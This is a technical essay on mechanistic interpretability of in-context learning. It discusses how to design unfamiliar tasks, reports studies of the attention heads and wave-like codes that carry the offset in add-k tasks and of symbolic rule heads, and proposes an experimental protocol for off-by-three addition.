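When researchers don't know what a language model saw in training, they need tasks designed so that the model is unlikely to have already learned the mapping from inputs to outputs. The 12-model comparison by Yan and colleagues included a familiar task among its "new" ones.

Low accuracy without demonstrations doesn't show that a task is unfamiliar to a model. "France →" could call for a capital, a language or a currency, so a model that knows every capital will often fail on it. GPT-J, for example, scores only 5.5% without demonstrations on capitals and other familiar tasks. Zero-shot accuracy mainly measures how well the query alone specifies the task. An instruction removes the ambiguity, but success with one doesn't show that the model has stored the whole task, because it may be combining familiar steps.

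### Four kinds of candidate task

#### Random pairings

The surest way to get a new mapping is to draw it at random, as in "lamp → 4, river → 9, chair → 2". But if the researcher draws each output independently, the demonstrations $S$ carry no information about a new input:

$$P(y_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{new}}, S) = P(y_{\text{new}})$$

No learner can do better than guess on "cloud →". The model can succeed only on inputs already in the prompt, by looking up the earlier pair. A common mistake is to treat this success as evidence that the model inferred a function.

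Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, put random pairings inside a task that does generalise. They replaced part of the vocabulary in a set of reviews with other words, so every "love" might become "today", and had models classify the sentiment. In the control condition, each occurrence of a word got a fresh random replacement, which made the code impossible to learn. With 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% on Amazon reviews with the consistent code and 64.7% with the random one, and with 50 demonstrations the gap grew to 10 points. Qwen 2.5 scored 9.5 points higher with the consistent code on a sentence-completion task, but no model gained more than 2 points from it on a pronoun task.

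The control is good because both versions leave the same words unchanged. However, the model may not be deciphering anything. If "today" keeps appearing in positive reviews, the model can associate it with the positive label without connecting it to "love". The researchers also favoured demonstrations that contained the query's substituted words, which makes this shortcut easier.

#### Altered versions of known tasks

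In off-by-one addition, the prompt contains demonstrations such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the correct answer to "3+3=" is 7. The model has to depart from ordinary addition, a rule it has learned well. The usual mistake in designing such tests is to include queries on which the old and new rules give the same answer.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) reports tests of Gemma-2 9B on base-8 addition, where some sums, such as 60+16=76, are the same as in base 10. With 32 demonstrations, the model got 93% of these sums right, but only 14% of those where just the last digit differs from the base-10 answer and 16% of those where both digits differ. An overall score would have hidden that the model mostly kept adding in base 10.

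#### Known rules on arbitrary symbols

A task can use an unfamiliar combination of words and still follow a familiar rule. For example, given "lamp river lamp, chair cloud chair, stone apple", the next word should be "stone". The model has probably never seen these words together, but it has seen a great deal of repetition.

Changing only the labels is weaker still, as Fang and colleagues point out, because readable inputs can still give the task away.

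#### Families with a free parameter

"Add $k$" is a family of tasks, one for each value of $k$. The model may have learned the family in training, but it has to infer $k$ from the demonstrations, and it can then apply $k$ to inputs that were not in the prompt. Leaving some values of $k$ out of the analysis does not make them new to the model, because every language model has been trained on examples of, say, adding 7.

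Task families are especially useful for testing vectors because all tasks in a family have the same inputs and the same kind of output. This makes a vector for the wrong $k$ an excellent control.

### How Llama infers the number to add

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the family of add-$k$ tasks in Llama-3-8B-instruct. Each prompt had five demonstrations, such as "5 → 8" and "41 → 44" for $k = 3$, followed by a query. The inputs ranged from 1 to 100 and $k$ from 1 to 30. The model was right 87% of the time.

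#### Finding the heads that carry the number

They built function vectors, but chose the heads differently from Todd and colleagues. Let $h_k$ be the average output of head $h$ on prompts that add $k$. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient $c_h$ between 0 and 1 and defined

$$v_k(c) = \sum_h c_h h_k$$

Then they searched for the coefficients that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{k,x}\big[\ell(x,\, x+k;\, v_k(c))\big] + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

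Here $\ell$ is the loss on the correct answer when the vector is added to a zero-shot prompt. The last term pushes most coefficients towards zero.

Only 33 heads had coefficients above 0.2, and summing their outputs gave 85% accuracy on zero-shot prompts. The 33 heads with the highest average indirect effect, the measure Todd and colleagues used, gave only 31%. A researcher who had used only this standard method might have concluded that no good vector existed.

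Many of the 33 heads might contribute only something general, such as "answer with a number". To check, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's average for a particular $k$ with its average over all values of $k$. This removes the information specific to $k$ but keeps what the tasks share. Accuracy was 79% when only three heads kept their information about $k$, 61% with two, and 21% with one. So three heads can carry most of the information about $k$, while the other 30 contribute the same thing for every $k$.

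These heads also matter when the demonstrations are present. Replacing their outputs with the averages over all $k$ cut five-shot accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to random sets of three other heads from the 33 usually made almost no difference. But 43% is still far above chance, so information about $k$ must also reach the answer by other routes.

#### A code made of waves

The outputs of each of the three heads for the 30 values of $k$ vary almost entirely within six dimensions, which account for 97% of the variance. Restricting the vectors to those dimensions lowered accuracy only from 79% to 76%. Hu and colleagues then found directions in this space along which the output follows a wave as $k$ increases:

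$$\text{coordinate} \approx \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{T} + \phi\right)$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so it records the last digit. A wave with period 50 changes slowly and separates 3 from 23.

The search covered many periods and phases, so a good fit alone is not very strong evidence. The interventions are more convincing. With only the four short-period directions kept in the most important head, the model usually got the last digit right, even when its full answer was wrong. Removing those directions produced last-digit errors, which accounted for nearly all the wrong answers.

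The low dimension is less surprising, because *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) predicts from regression models that task information should be concentrated in a small subspace when tasks differ along only a few coordinates.

#### What each demonstration adds

A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens of the prompt, so Hu and colleagues could measure how much each token contributes to the six-dimensional code. The output numbers, such as the "8" in "5 → 8", contributed the most.

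When each demonstration in a prompt added a different number, the signal from each output matched the vector for its own difference, $y_i - x_i$. In a prompt with "5 → 8" and "10 → 19", for example, the "8" would contribute a signal for 3 and the "19" a signal for 9. So the model has already computed the difference at each output number, and the three heads combine the results. This is much closer to estimating a parameter from data than to recognising a task by its format. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* describes a similar process in other simple tasks, where the demonstrations' signals roughly add together and clear examples contribute more than ambiguous ones.

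The signals from different demonstrations also seem to compensate for each other. Across prompts with the same $k$, when one demonstration's signal was unusually strong, signals from others tended to be weaker. In the most important head, the correlations between the ten pairs of demonstrations summed to about −1.7 on average. The lowest possible sum for five variables is −2.5, so the compensation is considerable. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction, but the evidence is only correlational. Planting an error in an early demonstration and tracking the later signals would test that claim better.

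### Whether the vector is an index or a parameter

The vector seems to hold $k$, the number to add, as a parameter, because its code follows the structure of the number and the model calculates it from the differences in the prompt. If the vector were only an index to 30 stored tasks, there would be no reason for 3, 13 and 23 to share part of their code. But addition itself comes from the weights, so the vector is probably best described as a call to a stored procedure, with an argument that the model inferred from the demonstrations.

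The structured code doesn't completely rule out a catalogue, because a model could have a separate routine for each "add $k$" and label the routines with its usual code for numbers. To distinguish the two possibilities, a researcher can construct a vector for a value of $k$ without using any prompts that demonstrate it. The vector should still work if the model treats $k$ as a parameter, but it might fail if the model uses a catalogue, which may have no entry for that value.

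Hu and colleagues excluded five values of $k$ from the search for coefficients, and the vectors for those values reached 87% accuracy, compared with 92% with in-context demonstrations. This shows that the choice of heads generalises, but it doesn't settle the question about catalogues, because each of those vectors came from prompts that demonstrated its own value of $k$.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) comes closer, with a two-layer transformer trained from scratch to add offsets spaced three apart. The model's task vectors lay almost exactly on a line, in order of offset size. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets, $(1-\beta)\,t_1 + \beta\, t_K$, moved the model's answers to the corresponding intermediate offset, and the right answer was nearly always among its top three. A vector that encodes the offset as a parameter should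 behave this way, but if training included the intermediate offsets, a catalogue arranged in order would give the same result.

Averaging two vectors would be a poor test in Llama. The vectors for adding 4 and adding 14 have the same short-period signal for the last digit, so their average would still encode a last digit of 4, while its long-period part would encode about 9. A better test would combine the short-period part of the vector for adding 3 with the long-period part of the vector for adding 24 and check whether the model adds 23.

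### Abstract rules on arbitrary tokens

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the repetition task from earlier, with random tokens and two rules. The third token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time after two demonstrations.

To separate a token from its role, they used pairs of prompts such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it plays the role of A in one and B in the other. Patching head outputs between such prompts pointed to three types of head:

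1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, attend from the third token of a demonstration to the matching earlier token and record which role it has.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, read those roles from the demonstrations and predict the role of the next token.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the query and make it the answer.

Disabling the top heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. Disabling control heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all the heads in the model were disabled. The outputs of the first two types contain some information about the particular tokens, so the roles are not fully abstract.

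Symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors. Across the model's heads, scores for the two roles had a correlation of 0.82, while the correlation with ordinary induction heads was 0.13. Part of the overlap is expected, because both scores measure how much a head's output at the last position changes the answer, and both were calculated on ABA and ABB prompts. The overlap doesn't show that function vectors for translation or antonyms work in the same way.

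In this task, a function vector only has to convey one bit, whether to use the first token or the second, and the retrieval heads then fetch that token. The vector therefore looks more like an index than a parameter, even though the tokens are arbitrary.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) tested the link to function vectors directly in Gemma 2-2B. Without demonstrations, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Adding a function vector raised this to 86%, while ten demonstrations raised it to 99%. A random vector of the same length gave 0%. When Wessel disabled nine retrieval heads, accuracy with the function vector fell to 13%, so the vector depends on later heads to find the token.

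Largely the same heads were active after one demonstration as after ten, but their effects were up to eight times as large after ten. Wessel concludes that the demonstrations strengthen a circuit that is already in the weights. This is good evidence that the model had already stored this task, and an example of low zero-shot accuracy on a task the model can already do. However, Wessel multiplied the vector by 25, and at its natural size it gave only 2%. The experiment therefore shows what the circuit can do with a strong signal, not how strong the signal normally is.

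### Accuracy with a vector and in context

Few studies report both figures for tasks of this kind. For the add-$k$ rows, the vector is the unweighted sum of the heads with the largest coefficients:

| Task and model | With vector | In context |
|---|---|---|
| Add $k$, Llama-3-8B-instruct | 85% | 87% |
| Add $k$, Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 64% |
| Add $k$, Llama-3.2-3B-instruct | 62% | 50% |
| Add $k$, Qwen-2.5-7B | 34% | 91% |
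| ABA rule, Gemma 2-2B | 86% | 99% |

In the two smaller Llama models, the vector scores higher than the demonstrations, probably because it is an average over 100 prompts and is therefore less noisy than anything the model can compute from five demonstrations. The low score in Qwen may be related to the way it splits numbers into single digits. Using the fitted coefficients as weights raised that score to 61%, still well below 91%.

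None of these tasks is completely unfamiliar, since all the models can already add and repeat. Single vectors did much worse on the less familiar tasks described earlier, regression with random weights and categorisation with arbitrary labels.

Off-by-one addition is the best-studied altered task, but Ye and colleagues do not report accuracy with an inserted vector. They did show that six heads in Gemma-2 9B are necessary for following the altered rule. With 16 demonstrations, the model followed the rule 86% of the time. When they replaced the six heads' outputs with those from ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

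The model therefore seems to calculate the ordinary sum and then correct it, with several heads each contributing part of the correction. When Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", one head made "4" more likely, another made "3" less likely, and a third favoured all larger digits. Together, they added one. The same heads also contributed to other offsets, to a letter cipher and to base-8 addition.

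### A protocol for off-by-three addition

A test of off-by-three addition in Llama-3 8B could build on these results. The model's tokenizer encodes each number up to 999 as a single token, so a patch at the last "=" can affect the whole answer. For the query "36+12=", off-by-three addition gives 51 instead of 48.

1. Write prompts with 32 demonstrations, such as "14+25=42" and "20+31=54". Leave out any demonstration with the same answer as the query, so that the model can't succeed by copying. Continue only if it follows the altered rule on most new queries, say 80%, because otherwise there is little for a vector to capture.
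2. Extract a task vector and a function vector from 100 prompts with different dummy queries. Choose the heads using off-by-three prompts, not familiar tasks. In Llama 2 7B, Ye and colleagues found no overlap between their off-by-one heads and the heads that Todd and colleagues had identified, and Wang found that heads which oppose the right answer on one task can support it on another.
3. Use half the queries to choose the layer and the strength of the vector, and test on the other half. Include late layers, since the six heads in Gemma-2 9B are spread between layers 25 and 39 of 42.
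4. Insert the same vector into every zero-shot test prompt. Record how often the model gives the ordinary sum, the sum plus three, the sum plus some other number, or something else. Also record the probabilities of 48 and 51, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.
5. Extract vectors for other offsets, fit how their coordinates change with the offset, and use the fit to construct a vector for +3 without any off-by-three prompts. Insert this vector as well.

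The experiment needs four controls. The first is a familiar task, such as naming capitals, run through the same procedure, because Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to induce tasks in zero-shot prompts in Gemma 3. If naming capitals also fails, a failure on off-by-three addition is little evidence about that task. A random vector of the same length controls for general disruption, a vector from ordinary sums controls for the format, and a vector from prompts in which every demonstration has a different offset controls for a general signal that the answers are wrong.

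The two readings predict different patterns for "36+12=":

| Test | Index to a stored task | Inferred parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from +3 prompts | 48, or 51 if +3 is a stored task | 51 |
| Typical errors | The ordinary sum or an unrelated answer | Near misses, such as 50 or 52 |
| Vector from mixed offsets | The ordinary sum | A spread of offsets |
| Vector constructed for +3 | 48 or an unrelated answer | 51 |

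The constructed vector is the most informative test, because a model might well have stored a small offset such as +3. If the constructed vector gives 51 and the controls don't, it becomes very hard to argue that the vector is an arbitrary index, though the ordinary addition would still come from the weights. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the researcher may have fitted the code badly. To measure how much accuracy is lost in fitting, the researcher can construct vectors for offsets whose extracted vectors work, and compare the two kinds.

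The model might also give 51 with demonstrations but 48 with every vector, even though the vectors work for capitals. This would fit an index that selects ordinary addition, but it would also fit a correction spread over several positions or worked out afresh for each query. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) notes that earlier vector experiments don't by themselves distinguish a fixed task direction from an operation that depends on the input.

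To narrow this down, the researcher could take the hidden states at the answers in an off-by-three prompt and patch them into a prompt with ordinary sums. In off-by-one addition, Ye and colleagues found heads at those positions that appear to encode the difference between the expected answer and the one in the prompt. If the patch makes the model answer 51, the demonstrations supplied the offset, and extracting at the last "=" missed it.
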